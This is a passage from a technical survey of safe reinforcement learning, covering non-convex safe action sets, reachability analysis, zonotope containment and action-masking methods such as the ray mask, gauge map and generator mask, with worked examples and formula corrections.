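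| $u_2$ | End state | $4x_1+x_2$ | $x_1+4x_2$ | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.98, 1.70) | 13.6 | 9.8 | yes |
| 0.8 | (3.27, 1.22) | 14.3 | 8.1 | no |
| 1.6 | (3.56, 0.74) | 15.0 | 6.5 | yes |

The safe action set is non-convex when two safe actions pass an obstacle on different sides and the action halfway between them ends inside it. Kochdumper and colleagues compute the reachable set for all actions at once, as a polynomial in the action. From this they derive one polynomial inequality for each side of the obstacle, and an action is safe if it satisfies at least one of them. Their method then finds the closest safe action by mixed-integer optimisation, which can handle either-or choices. Masking would require describing the safe set as a single region, which this method avoids.

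Using discrete time steps can also make the safe action set non-convex. The linear inequality from a control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach danger at a given instant, and it leaves a convex set of actions even next to an obstacle. A discrete-time version limits where the system may be after a whole step. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting optimisation problem is generally non-convex. The safe set can be non-convex because the agent can pass an obstacle on either side within one step.

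### Replacing an obstacle with a half-plane

The simplest remedy is to give up the actions behind a straight line. Stolz and colleagues did this for one of their test environments, in which an agent moves across a plane to a goal and has to avoid a round obstacle. Let $s$ be the agent's position, $o$ the obstacle's centre and $r$ its radius. The vector $n=(o-s)/\|o-s\|$ has length one and points from the agent to the centre. The next position, $s+a$, then has to satisfy

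$$n^\top(s+a)\le n^\top o-r$$

The boundary of this half-plane touches the obstacle at the point closest to the agent. In the example above, the condition is $x\le 0.7$, so it gives the largest possible convex region.

To fit a zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_i$ into the half-plane, it is enough to check the zonotope's furthest point in the direction $n$:

$$n^\top(s+c)+\sum_i|n^\top g_i|\le n^\top o-r$$

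This adds one constraint to the optimisation. In this environment, the regions covered on average 70% of the action range.

Stolz and colleagues print a different offset, $n^\top(o-n)\,r$, which looks like a misplaced bracket, since $n^\top(o-nr)$ equals $n^\top o-r$. Anyone who implements the method should use $n^\top o-r$. In the example, the printed offset gives $x\le 0.1$, which is safe but stricter than necessary. For an obstacle of radius 2 centred at (5, 0), it gives $x\le 8$, which is unsafe because the obstacle begins at $x=3$. In their 2026 paper on truncated distributions, Stolz and colleagues print $n^\top o-r$ and extend the method to several obstacles and any number of dimensions, with one half-space per obstacle.

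For this simple agent, the half-planes always leave at least one action, because an agent outside all the obstacles can stay where it is. They also make the whole move safe, not just its end point, because the agent starts and ends in the half-plane, so the straight path between the two points lies in it too. A control barrier function gives the same constraint. If $h$ is the distance to the obstacle's edge and $\alpha(h)=h$, the barrier condition in the example is again $x\le 0.7$.

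The agent can still get past without the lost actions, because the half-plane turns as the agent moves, but losing them can slow it down. If the goal is at (3, 0), an agent with the exact safe set can get there in three moves, through (1, 0.6) and (2, 0.6). With the half-plane, the first move takes the agent at most 0.7 to the right, so it needs at least four moves.

A car or drone with momentum may be clear of the obstacle after one step but unable to avoid hitting it later, so the half-plane constraint has to apply to an invariant set or to a whole braking manoeuvre.

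### Finding every safe state

A more ambitious approach is to compute all the safe states, whatever their shape, and derive the safe actions from them. Stolz and colleagues point out that exact computation is impossible for many classes of system. *Hybrid* systems switch between several sets of dynamics, as a walking robot does when its foot touches the ground. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that finding their exact reachable sets is undecidable in general, so no program can do it for every hybrid system, however long it runs.

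*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* comes closest to the exact answer for systems with few state variables. It assigns each state a value $V(s)$, which is the smallest distance to failure that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. For a system without disturbances that moves from $s$ to $f(s,a)$ in one time step, the value satisfies

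$$V(s)=\min\big\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\,\big\}$$

Here $l(s)$ is the current distance to failure, negative if the system has already failed. The method models a disturbance as an opponent that minimizes the value. An action is safe if $V(f(s,a))\ge 0$. The safe set can have dents, holes or separate pieces, because the method only stores a number for each point on a grid of states.

The size of that grid is the problem. Wang and colleagues use a grid of about 159 million points to compute the safe states of a small car on a race track. The car's state has five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a grid with 101 points per axis has more than 10¹² points in six dimensions, and storing one number for each takes several terabytes. Trying out the actions on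 a grid as well multiplies the work by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions.

Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six state variables on standard hardware. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at five or six and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes. That is too slow to repeat whenever an obstacle moves. Methods that propagate zonotopes scale better because the computation they require grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. However, Wang and colleagues note that these methods introduce errors that can accumulate from step to step.

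Neural networks can handle many more state variables because they learn to approximate $V$ instead of storing it on a grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train such networks for systems with up to 80 state variables. On the 80-variable system, a test system with a known solution, the false positive rate was 2.1%. On a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate, the network marked 0.14% of the failing states as safe, and it marked as unsafe 20% of the states from which the learned controller survived.

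*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests a learned method on a quadrotor with ten state variables flying among spherical obstacles. The method recovered 99.5% of a reference safe set when there were few obstacles but only 79% when there were many. Between 0.004% and 0.16% of the test flights ended in a collision, depending on the setting.

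These error rates are low, but a verified safe action set must not contain any unsafe actions. Feng and colleagues certify part of what their networks learn, but only statistically. They show with very high confidence that at most 1% of the states in the certified set lead to a violation. A mask based on such a network would therefore be suitable only where rare failures are tolerable.

### Testing whether one set fits inside another

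Even when all the sets are convex, exact computation with them can be slow. The cone program that computes a safe region has to ensure that one zonotope, the reachable set, lies inside another, the invariant set. Kulmburg and Althoff showed in 2021 that this containment problem is co-NP-complete. A single point of the reachable set outside the invariant set is enough to show that containment fails, but no known method always finds such a point, or rules one out, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Such a method would also solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

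The difficulty comes from how zonotopes are represented. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* that the problem is easy if the outer set is given as a list of inequalities, one for each flat side. One then only has to find the inner set's furthest point in the direction each side faces. But a zonotope is given as a list of generators, and converting it can produce an enormous number of inequalities. With $P$ generators in $n$ dimensions, it can have up to $2\binom{P}{n-1}$ sides. The maximum is 753,984 for 36 generators in six dimensions, as in the zonotope that Stolz and colleagues use for the walking robot, and 4.6 billion for 40 generators in twelve dimensions.

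Checking only some of the directions takes less computation, but it can accept unsafe actions. In the truncated-distributions paper, Stolz and colleagues describe the quadrotor's safe actions with one inequality for each generator of the invariant set and of the disturbance, using the generator itself as the direction. These directions work for a box, whose sides are at right angles to its generators, but they can fail for a slanted set. For example, a parallelogram around the origin with generators (1, 0) and (1, 1) does not contain the point (2, −1), yet the point passes the test in both directions and in their opposites. The inequalities as printed therefore do not prove safety in general.

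The cone program uses a different shortcut, from Sadraddini and Tedrake's *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019). Its linear conditions never accept a zonotope that sticks out, but they can reject one that fits, so their errors may exclude safe actions but never let in unsafe ones. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) describes the test as fast and consistently reliable in practice, and proves how precise it is.

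Eisenbrand and colleagues have since narrowed the theoretical gap. They report that Kulmburg and colleagues' algorithm can misjudge the size of the largest zonotope that fits by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of generators. Their own algorithm has a worst-case factor proportional to $\sqrt{d/\log d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, which doesn't grow with the number of generators. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this if it can only test whether individual points belong to the outer set. But their algorithm relies on random sampling and has a small chance of wrongly reporting that a zonotope fits, so the older test is better for a safety proof.

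### Covering a set with boxes and searching it

If one convex region excludes too many safe actions, several might keep more of them. In the example with the round obstacle, three boxes keep 98% of the safe actions, compared with 89% for the half-plane. The first box is the region with $x\le 0.7$. The other two lie in the corners above and below the unsafe region, where $x$ is between 0.7 and 1 and $y$ is above 0.46 or below −0.46. In the steering example, two intervals cover all the safe actions.

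In their truncated-distributions paper, Stolz and colleagues point out that a finite number of boxes can approximate practically any bounded set as closely as one likes, but the effort grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Using large boxes in the interior and small ones only at the edge doesn't avoid this, because the number of small boxes needed at the edge also grows exponentially. If each axis is divided into 20 intervals, the boundary of a region crosses a few dozen cells in two dimensions but can cross millions in six.

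A non-convex set is also hard to search. Action projection must find the safe action closest to the raw action. When Stolz and colleagues evaluate a trained agent, they similarly search for the most probable safe action, which is the one closest to the policy's mean, measured in standard deviations. In a convex set, a solver that keeps moving to closer points until there are none ends at the closest point overall. But in the steering example, if the mean is 0.1, a solver that starts at −1 moves right until it reaches −0.3 and stops, at a distance of 0.4. It misses the closest safe action, 0.4, which is only 0.3 away, because it would have to cross the unsafe gap to get there.

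When one gap splits the safe set in two, the solver can search both pieces. But if a route passes ten obstacles and can go either side of each, there may be 1,024 combinations of sides to search. Optimising over a non-convex set is *NP-hard* in general. A method that solved every case in polynomial time would do the same for many well-known hard problems, and nobody has found one.

### Sets that can bend and split

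Another option is a set representation that can describe non-convex shapes. According to *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019), almost all the usual representations are convex, but *polynomial zonotopes* are an exception. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each generator by a single factor between −1 and 1, while a polynomial zonotope can also use powers and products of these factors. For example, the points $(\beta_1,\ \beta_1^2+0.2\beta_2)$ form a curved strip that contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 1).

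Polynomial zonotopes can bend but can't split, because the factors vary continuously and so do the points they produce. Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, remove this restriction by adding polynomial equations that the factors have to satisfy. The safe set from the steering example can then be written as

$$\big\{\,0.025+0.675\,\beta_1+(0.325-0.025\,\beta_1)\,\beta_2:\ \beta_1^2=1,\ |\beta_2|\le 1\,\big\}$$

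The equation allows only two values for $\beta_1$. With $\beta_1=-1$, the formula gives the interval from −1 to −0.3, and with $\beta_1=1$, it gives the interval from 0.4 to 1.

Kochdumper and Althoff compare common representations by whether combining two sets of one kind gives another set of the same kind. Intersections matter because an action has to satisfy every safety condition, and unions matter because of either-or choices:

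| Representation | Can be non-convex? | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | no | yes | no |
| Zonotope | no | no | no |
| Polytope | no | yes | no |
| Polynomial zonotope | yes | no | no |
| Level set of a function | yes | yes, but without a closed formula | yes, but without a closed formula |
| Constrained polynomial zonotope | yes | yes | yes |

For constrained polynomial zonotopes, each of these operations takes at most polynomial time in the size of the description, but using the resulting set can be hard. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) points out that checking such sets for collisions means solving a non-convex problem. Even deciding whether a set contains any points can be hard, because this can encode the NP-complete problem of dividing numbers $w_1,\dots,w_k$ into two groups with equal sums. Equations of the form $\beta_i^2=1$ make each factor $\beta_i$ either −1 or 1, which assigns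 each number to a group, and the equation $w_1\beta_1+\dots+w_k\beta_k=0$ makes the two sums equal.

A mask built on such a set would have to draw actions from it at every step, so a compact description is not enough. Stolz and colleagues mention constrained polynomial zonotopes only as a direction for future work on masking. Basic tools for these sets are still being developed. For example, *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* (Gheorghe, Stoican and Alanwar, 2026) works out conditions for one of them to lie inside another.

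### Worst cases and practical costs

Results such as NP-hardness describe how the effort for the hardest inputs grows with problem size, so a particular small non-convex problem can still be easy to solve. For instance, the area outside a round obstacle is non-convex, but finding the closest point in it only requires moving straight away from the centre.

The computation needed for a Hamilton–Jacobi grid grows with the number of state variables, which is twelve for the 3D quadrotor. Covering the safe actions with boxes depends instead on the number of action variables, which is only four for this drone, so it may be feasible even when a grid over the states is not. The difficulty of exact containment tests depends mostly on the number of generators, which the designer can limit. The number of either-or combinations depends on how many obstacles are within reach during the next step, often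 only one or two.

Computing a convex approximation of the safe action set slows training. With their fastest mask, Stolz and colleagues needed 1.5 hours to train an agent on the 3D quadrotor, compared with 0.5 hours without a mask. In the environment with the round obstacle, training took 42 minutes instead of 3, a larger relative increase because simulating the agent takes almost no time there. Stolz and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to computing the safe sets.

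A longer training run is often acceptable in a simulator, but a moving vehicle has to find its safe actions before the next time step begins. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that in complex situations where computing this set takes too long, the only feasible option is to replace an unsafe action with a failsafe one.

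## How can an agent's actions be remapped into a convex safe set?

A remapping mask turns each raw action $a$ into an executed action $\tilde a=g(a)$, where every output of $g$ lies in the verified safe action set. Many functions satisfy this condition, and they can map the same raw action to different safe actions.

The agent from the previous section is at the origin and chooses a move with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Because of the round obstacle on its right, its verified safe set is the box $[-1,0.7]\times[-1,1]$. If the policy draws (1, 0.5), rescaling each axis gives (0.7, 0.5), the ray mask gives about (0.7, 0.37), and the closely related gauge map gives (0.7, 0.425).

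### Rescaling each axis

The interval mask of Krasowski and colleagues applies the rescaling formula given earlier to each axis separately. With $m_i$ and $h_i$ for the centre and half-width of the full range on axis $i$, and $\tilde m_i$ and $\tilde h_i$ for those of the safe range, the formula becomes

$$\tilde a_i=\tilde m_i+\frac{\tilde h_i}{h_i}\,(a_i-m_i)$$

On the first axis, the safe range has centre −0.15 and half-width 0.85, so 1 becomes 0.7. The second axis is unrestricted, so 0.5 stays the same.

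The two boxes can have different centres, as they do in the example, and the mask still covers exactly the safe box. A raw action of 0 on the first axis becomes −0.15, so a policy that outputs zeros backs away from the obstacle. Letting the centre move also helps the braking car from earlier, which could reach a state where no interval centred on 0 was safe.

What happens to the gradient? In the steering example, where the mask multiplies every action by 0.4, a policy with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5 produces executed actions with mean 0.08 and standard deviation 0.2. A draw of 0.6 becomes 0.24. The score of the executed action with respect to the policy's mean is

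$$0.4\cdot\frac{0.24-0.08}{0.2^2}=1.6$$

The score of the raw action is $(0.6-0.2)/0.5^2$, which is also 1.6. A learner can therefore get the right gradient by combining the score at the raw action with the reward for the executed action.

The policy update must not use the executed action in the raw Gaussian's score. A raw action of 0.3 is above the policy's mean of 0.2 and has a score of 0.4, but its executed value of 0.12 is below the mean and would get a score of −0.32. If the action turned out well, the update would lower the mean when it should raise it. Krasowski and colleagues advise against training on the transformed action because this mask changes nearly all actions.

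Rescaling also works for deterministic policies, and *CAMEL* (2025) uses it with TD3. The policy network outputs numbers between 0 and 1, and the mask rescales them to an interval around the action from a large language model's policy. Training switches randomly between masked and unmasked actions, which is suitable for a relevance mask but would void a safety guarantee.

When an axis-aligned box fits the safe sets badly, Krasowski and colleagues suggest finding better axes by applying principal component analysis to the safe sets of many states in advance. For a drone whose two thrusts must nearly match, the safe set is a thin diagonal strip. The sum and difference of the thrusts would be good axes because they turn this strip into an axis-aligned box.

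### Moving actions along a ray

The ray mask of Stolz and colleagues pulls each action straight towards the centre $c$ of the safe set. Let $d$ be the direction from $c$ to the raw action. In this direction, let $\lambda_{\text{safe}}(d)$ be the distance from $c$ to the edge of the safe set and $\lambda_{\text{full}}(d)$ the distance to the edge of the full action range. The mask is

$$g(a)=c+k(d)\,(a-c),\qquad k(d)=\frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(d)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(d)}$$

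In the example, $c$ is (−0.15, 0). The raw action (1, 0.5) lies on the edge of the full range, 1.25 from $c$, and the ray towards it leaves the safe set after 0.93. The factor $k$ is therefore 0.74, and the executed action is

$$(-0.15,\,0)+0.74\cdot(1.15,\,0.5)\approx(0.7,\,0.37)$$

The sideways part of the move shrinks from 0.5 to 0.37, although every sideways value between −1 and 1 was allowed.

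The ray mask and interval rescaling agree on a box-shaped safe set only if the box is a uniformly scaled copy of the action range about the same centre. Stolz and colleagues write that the two masks are mathematically equivalent when the safe set is an interval, by which they mean a box in several dimensions, but this is not true in general. Rescaling sends the centre of the action range to the centre of the safe box, whereas the ray mask leaves the centre of the safe box where it is. Both masks are one-to-one, so they can agree only if the two centres coincide. The ray mask then preserves every direction from that centre, and rescaling does so only if it shrinks all axes by the same factor. For example, if the action range is $[-1,1]^2$ and the safe set is $[-0.5,0.5]\times[-1,1]$, rescaling maps (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) and the ray mask maps it to (0.5, 0.25).

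For a one-dimensional action, rescaling and the ray mask are always equivalent when the action range and the safe interval share a centre, but they differ when the centre shifts. For example, with the range [−1, 1] and the safe interval [−1, 0.7], rescaling maps a raw action of 0 to −0.15, while the ray mask maps it to about −0.04.

### Why the ray mask is one-to-one

The proof treats each ray from $c$ separately. The points on a ray have the form $c+td$, where $t$ runs from 0 to $\lambda_{\text{full}}(d)$. The mask replaces $t$ by $k(d)\,t$, and the factor $k(d)$ is the same for every point on the ray. If $c$ is strictly inside the safe set, $k(d)$ is positive, so each distance from 0 to $\lambda_{\text{safe}}(d)$ comes from exactly one value of $t$.

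The mask keeps each action on its ray from $c$, and different rays meet only at $c$. Therefore, no two raw actions map to the same executed action, and every safe action has a raw action that maps to it. The inverse divides by $k(d)$ instead of multiplying by it.

As Walter and colleagues point out, the safe set only has to be *star-shaped* about $c$, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from $c$ to each of its points. The proof therefore still holds if the set is not convex or $c$ is not its exact centre. The true safe set in the example, a square with a round bite missing, is not convex but is star-shaped about (−0.15, 0). A ray mask that used this set would leave (1, 0.5) unchanged, because that move just clears the obstacle and its ray reaches the edge of the action range without leaving the safe set.

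The choice of $c$ affects how strongly the mask compresses actions. If $c$ were (0.6, 0), the mask would compress the actions between $c$ and the right edge of the range to a quarter of their original length. Walter and colleagues suggest that a point other than the geometric centre could be better when the safe set lies in a corner of the action range.

### Why the Jacobian drops out of the score

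Because the mask is one-to-one, the standard rule for changing variables gives the probability density of the executed action:

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{k(d)^N},\qquad a=g^{-1}(\tilde a)$$

Here $N$ is the number of action dimensions. The denominator is the determinant of the mask's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, and it measures how much the mask shrinks a small volume around $a$. Lengths along the ray shrink by the factor $k$, and so do lengths across it, because neighbouring rays are closer together nearer to $c$. If $k$ varies between rays, the variation shears the volume but doesn't change its size.

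Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\tilde\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-N\log k(d)$$

For a given state and executed action, $k(d)$ and $a$ depend only on the geometry of the sets, not on the policy's parameters $\theta$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ therefore removes the last term:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\tilde\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

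Stolz and colleagues prove this result for the ray mask, and the same argument covers any one-to-one mask that doesn't depend on $\theta$, including rescaling. They conclude that PPO's gradient is the same whether the ray mask is treated as part of the policy or the environment. The log-probability itself does change, which matters for algorithms that use entropy.

Some methods differentiate the reward through the mask, so they need its Jacobian. Walter and colleagues, who train policies by differentiating through a simulator, prove that the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank wherever it exists, so the mask never eliminates any direction of the gradient. When the safe set is a ball inside a larger ball with the same centre, the mask in ordinary coordinates is $g(a)=ka$ with $k<1$, and it multiplies every component of the gradient by $k$. Walter and colleagues conclude that the mask weakens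 the gradient only along the ray in this case, which is true if angles describe the other directions.

### Leaving safe actions closer to where they were

The ray mask moves safe actions along with unsafe ones. Walter and colleagues reduce this by making the compression uneven. If the raw action is at distance $\lambda_a$ from the centre, their *hyperbolic ray mask* puts the executed action at the distance

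$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}\cdot\frac{\tanh(\lambda_a/\lambda_{\text{safe}})}{\tanh(\lambda_{\text{full}}/\lambda_{\text{safe}})}$$

The function tanh rises almost in a straight line near 0 and then levels off towards 1. For the steering wheel with a safe range from −0.4 to 0.4, the two versions compare as follows:

| Raw action | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
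| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Safe actions near the centre barely change, though one at the edge of the safe range still shrinks by almost a quarter. The drawback is that the mapping is nearly flat for clearly unsafe actions. At a raw action of 1, a small change in the raw action changes the executed one by only 2.7% as much, compared with 40% for the linear version. A method that differentiates through the mask therefore gets little signal from them.

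### The gauge map

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, had already built a mask that works along rays. In their review, Krasowski and colleagues list it among the masking methods for power systems, but they also write that no masking method for continuous actions existed.

Their mask uses the *gauge* of a vector $v$ with respect to a set $\mathcal{Q}$ that contains the origin in its interior. The gauge $\gamma_{\mathcal{Q}}(v)$ is the factor by which one has to scale $\mathcal{Q}$ so that $v$ lies exactly on its edge. It is below 1 for points inside the set and above 1 for points outside. If linear inequalities $F_i^\top v\le g_i$ describe the set, the gauge is

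$$\gamma_{\mathcal{Q}}(v)=\max_i\frac{F_i^\top v}{g_i}$$

The policy network outputs a point $v$ in a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The mask keeps the direction of $v$ and changes its length so that its gauge in the safe set equals its gauge in the cube. The latter is just the largest coordinate in absolute value, $\|v\|_\infty$:

$$G(v)=\frac{\|v\|_\infty}{\gamma_{\mathcal{Q}}(v)}\,v$$

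A point halfway to the edge of the cube thus lands halfway to the edge of the safe set. Since the safe set may not contain the origin, the method first subtracts an interior point from the set, then adds it back to the mapped action. In the example, subtracting (−0.15, 0) gives the box $[-0.85,0.85]\times[-1,1]$. The gauge of (1, 0.5) in this box is 1/0.85, so the map gives (0.85, 0.425), and adding the interior point back gives (0.7, 0.425).

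The gauge map's result differs from the ray mask's only because the gauge map measures the network's output from the centre of the cube, whereas the ray mask measures the raw action from the centre of the safe set. Tabas and Zhang also prove that the map, in the form $\gamma_{\mathcal{P}}(v)/\gamma_{\mathcal{Q}}(v)\cdot v$, is one-to-one between any two convex polytopes $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ with the origin in their interiors. Subtracting $c$ from the action range, the safe set and the raw action turns this formula into the ray mask, because the ratio of the two gauges is then $\lambda_{\text{safe}}/\lambda_{\text{full}}$.

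Their method also avoids solving an optimisation problem at each step. The application is a power grid in which batteries, wind turbines and similar sources help to keep the frequency stable. The dynamics are linear, $s'=Ms+Ba+w$, and the invariant set is a polytope. Each of its sides, $v^\top s'\le b$, turns directly into a limit on the action:

$$v^\top B\,a\le b-v^\top M s-\max_w v^\top w$$

The last term is the same in every state, so one can compute it in advance. The interior point is $Ks$, the output of a linear controller that the method computes together with the invariant set. Tabas and Zhang prove that $Ks$ lies strictly inside the safe action set whenever the state lies strictly inside the invariant set.

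They trained the policy with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, by differentiating through the gauge map. Three years later, Stolz and colleagues listed deterministic policies as future work for their masks.

### Choosing actions in generator space

The generator mask of Stolz and colleagues uses the definition of a zonotope as the mapping itself. The policy doesn't choose an action directly. It chooses how much of each generator to use, as a latent action $z$ with $P$ coordinates between −1 and 1, and the mask computes

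$$\tilde a=c+Gz$$

Every latent action in this cube gives a safe action, by the definition of a zonotope. The number of generators must stay the same even when the safe set changes from state to state, because it fixes the size of the network's output. The generators should also keep their order and sign. Otherwise the same change in a latent coordinate could increase thrust in one state and reduce it in the next. A template with fixed generator directions, such as the one the cone program uses, ensures this.

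If the safe set is a box with one generator per axis, the generator mask is the same as interval rescaling, so this half of the claimed equivalence is correct. The 3D quadrotor task has such a template, so its generator mask is interval rescaling with a movable centre. The ray mask on that task is in general a different function.

The distribution of the executed actions is easy to derive as long as one ignores the limits on $z$. Let $z$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The executed action is a linear function of $z$, so it is Gaussian too, with mean $c+G\mu$. Its deviation from this mean is $G(z-\mu)$, and its covariance is therefore

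$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(z-\mu)(z-\mu)^\top G^\top\big]=G\Sigma G^\top$$

Consider a safe set centred at the origin with generators (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.5). If the latent coordinates are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the covariance is

$$G\Sigma G^\top=\sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}0.3125&0.0625\\0.0625&0.3125\end{pmatrix}$$

The two executed coordinates have a correlation of 0.2, because the middle generator moves both at once.

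With more generators than action dimensions, different latent actions can have the same effect. The latent action (1, 0, 0) gives (0.5, 0). The latent action (0.5, 1, −0.5) gives

$$0.5\,(0.5,0)+1\,(0.25,0.25)-0.5\,(0,0.5)=(0.5,\,0)$$

So does every point on the line between them. The choice of latent points narrows near the corners of the safe set, and only (1, 1, 1) reaches the corner (0.75, 0.75). With many generators, random latent coordinates also tend to cancel out, so an untrained policy mostly tries actions near the centre.

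The mask has no inverse in this case, and the change-of-variables argument fails. One can instead differentiate the log-density of the executed Gaussian directly. With respect to the mean, Stolz and colleagues obtain

$$\nabla_\mu\log\tilde\pi=G^\top\big(G\Sigma G^\top\big)^{-1}(\tilde a-c-G\mu)$$

The generators must span all action dimensions, because otherwise the matrix in the middle has no inverse. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the executed action (0.5, 0) has a score of about (0.83, 0.33, −0.17). The latent scores are (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, −0.5). They differ only along a direction that has no effect on the executed action, and the formula removes the component in that direction. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) covers the general case where the environment depends only on a transformed action, and proves that such scores reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

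If there are as many generators as action dimensions and $G$ is invertible, the mask is one-to-one, so the score equals the latent score, as with the other masks.

### The Gaussian has to be clipped first

All these masks guarantee safety only if the raw or latent action is within the mask's input range, but a Gaussian can produce values outside that range. In the obstacle example, the ray mask would turn a raw action of (2, 0) into (1.44, 0), which is inside the obstacle. With the three generators above, the latent action (1.5, 1, 0) gives (1, 0.25), which is unsafe because no safe action has a first coordinate above 0.75. The raw or latent action therefore has to be clipped to its range before masking.

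The printed formula for the generator mask leaves out this step. A Gaussian with covariance $G\Sigma G^\top$ assigns some probability to unsafe actions, so it can't be the distribution of a policy that executes only safe actions. The mismatch grows with the number of generators. If each latent coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, about 13% of draws with three generators have at least one coordinate outside its limits, compared with 81% for the walking robot's 36 generators.

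Clipping also makes the score formula for the generator mask unreliable. The latent actions (0, 2, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0.5) both map to (0.5, 0.5) before clipping, so the formula gives them the same score. But clipping changes the first to (0, 1, 0), which maps to (0.25, 0.25), so the environment receives a different action for each.

A simple solution is to treat the clipping and the mask as part of the environment, and to evaluate the score at the unclipped latent action. The policy gradient formula holds for any environment, including one that clips its inputs. This contradicts *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which warns that combining the score of an unclipped action with the value of the clipped one biases the gradient towards actions outside the limits. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) supports the simple solution. It proves that its own estimator is unbiased and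 offers it as a lower-variance alternative to the conventional one.

*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) examines policies that avoid hard clipping by passing the Gaussian through tanh, which keeps every coordinate strictly between −1 and 1. Latent values above about 1.47 or below about −1.47 land in the outermost 5% of the range on that side. The squashed distribution is no longer Gaussian, so the covariance formula doesn't apply here either, but the latent score remains valid.

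*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) combines both steps in one function, which moves points along rays and maps the whole unbounded space one-to-one onto the interior of the safe set. A policy that uses this function can approach the edge of the safe set but never reach it, which is a slight drawback when the best action, such as full braking, lies on the edge.

### What each mapping costs

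The work per action depends mostly on how the program describes the safe set:

| Mask | Safe set it needs | Network outputs | One-to-one before clipping? | Work per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rescaling | axis-aligned box | one per action dimension | yes | one multiplication and a few additions per axis |
| Ray mask | star-shaped set with a known interior point | one per action dimension | yes | two distances to a boundary |
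| Gauge map | polytope given by inequalities, with a known interior point | one per action dimension | yes | one ratio per inequality |
| Generator mask | zonotope with a fixed number of generators | one per generator | only if $G$ has an inverse | one matrix–vector product |

For the ray mask, the distance to the edge of a box has a simple formula. For a zonotope, it takes a linear program, which finds the largest $\alpha$ for which $c+\alpha d$ still lies in the set:

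$$\max_{\alpha,\,\beta}\ \alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha d=G\beta,\quad \|\beta\|_\infty\le 1$$

Stolz and colleagues write this as a minimisation, which finds the boundary point on the opposite side. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so the distance is the same, but anyone who implements the minimisation has to reverse the sign.

The walking robot's safe set never changes, so training needs no cone program and the extra training time comes from the mapping itself. Training took 21 minutes without a mask, 33 with the generator mask and 58 with the ray mask. The ray mask needs a linear program here only because it uses a zonotope. The exact safe set is a ball, whose edge is equally far from the centre in every direction, so a ray mask that used the ball would need no optimisation.

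When the safe set changes with the state, finding its centre can take more time than the mapping. In a pendulum experiment with PPO, Walter and colleagues found that the ray mask made training 8.1 times slower, while projection, which doesn't need a centre, made it 4.5 times slower. They used a general-purpose optimisation library and expect a custom solver to be faster.

Tabas and Zhang (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks*, found instead that the gauge map was faster than projection, taking 1.5 milliseconds to compute a plan rather than 24. They used the map to keep a plan of five control inputs within its limits, on a small system with three state variables. Their safe set was already a list of inequalities, and a linear function computed in advance supplied an interior point, so the controller had no optimisation problem to solve while running.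 This advantage depends on the list of inequalities being short. The walking robot's 36-generator zonotope could have hundreds of thousands of sides, and for such a set, finding the edge takes less computation with a linear program.

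## How can the policy's distribution be cut off at the edge of the safe set?

Truncation, unlike the remapping masks, leaves safe actions where they are. Inside the safe set, the truncated policy is $\pi_m=\pi_\theta/Z_\theta$, with the normalising constant

$$Z_\theta(s)=\int_{\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,da'$$

Stolz and colleagues call this the *distributional mask*. Most of its difficulties come from $Z_\theta$. Moving the bell curve changes how much of it lies in the safe set, so $Z_\theta$ depends on the policy's parameters and, unlike the Jacobian of a remapping mask, doesn't drop out of the score.

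### The score of a truncated policy

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_m(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta(s)$$

The last term has a simple meaning. Since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$,

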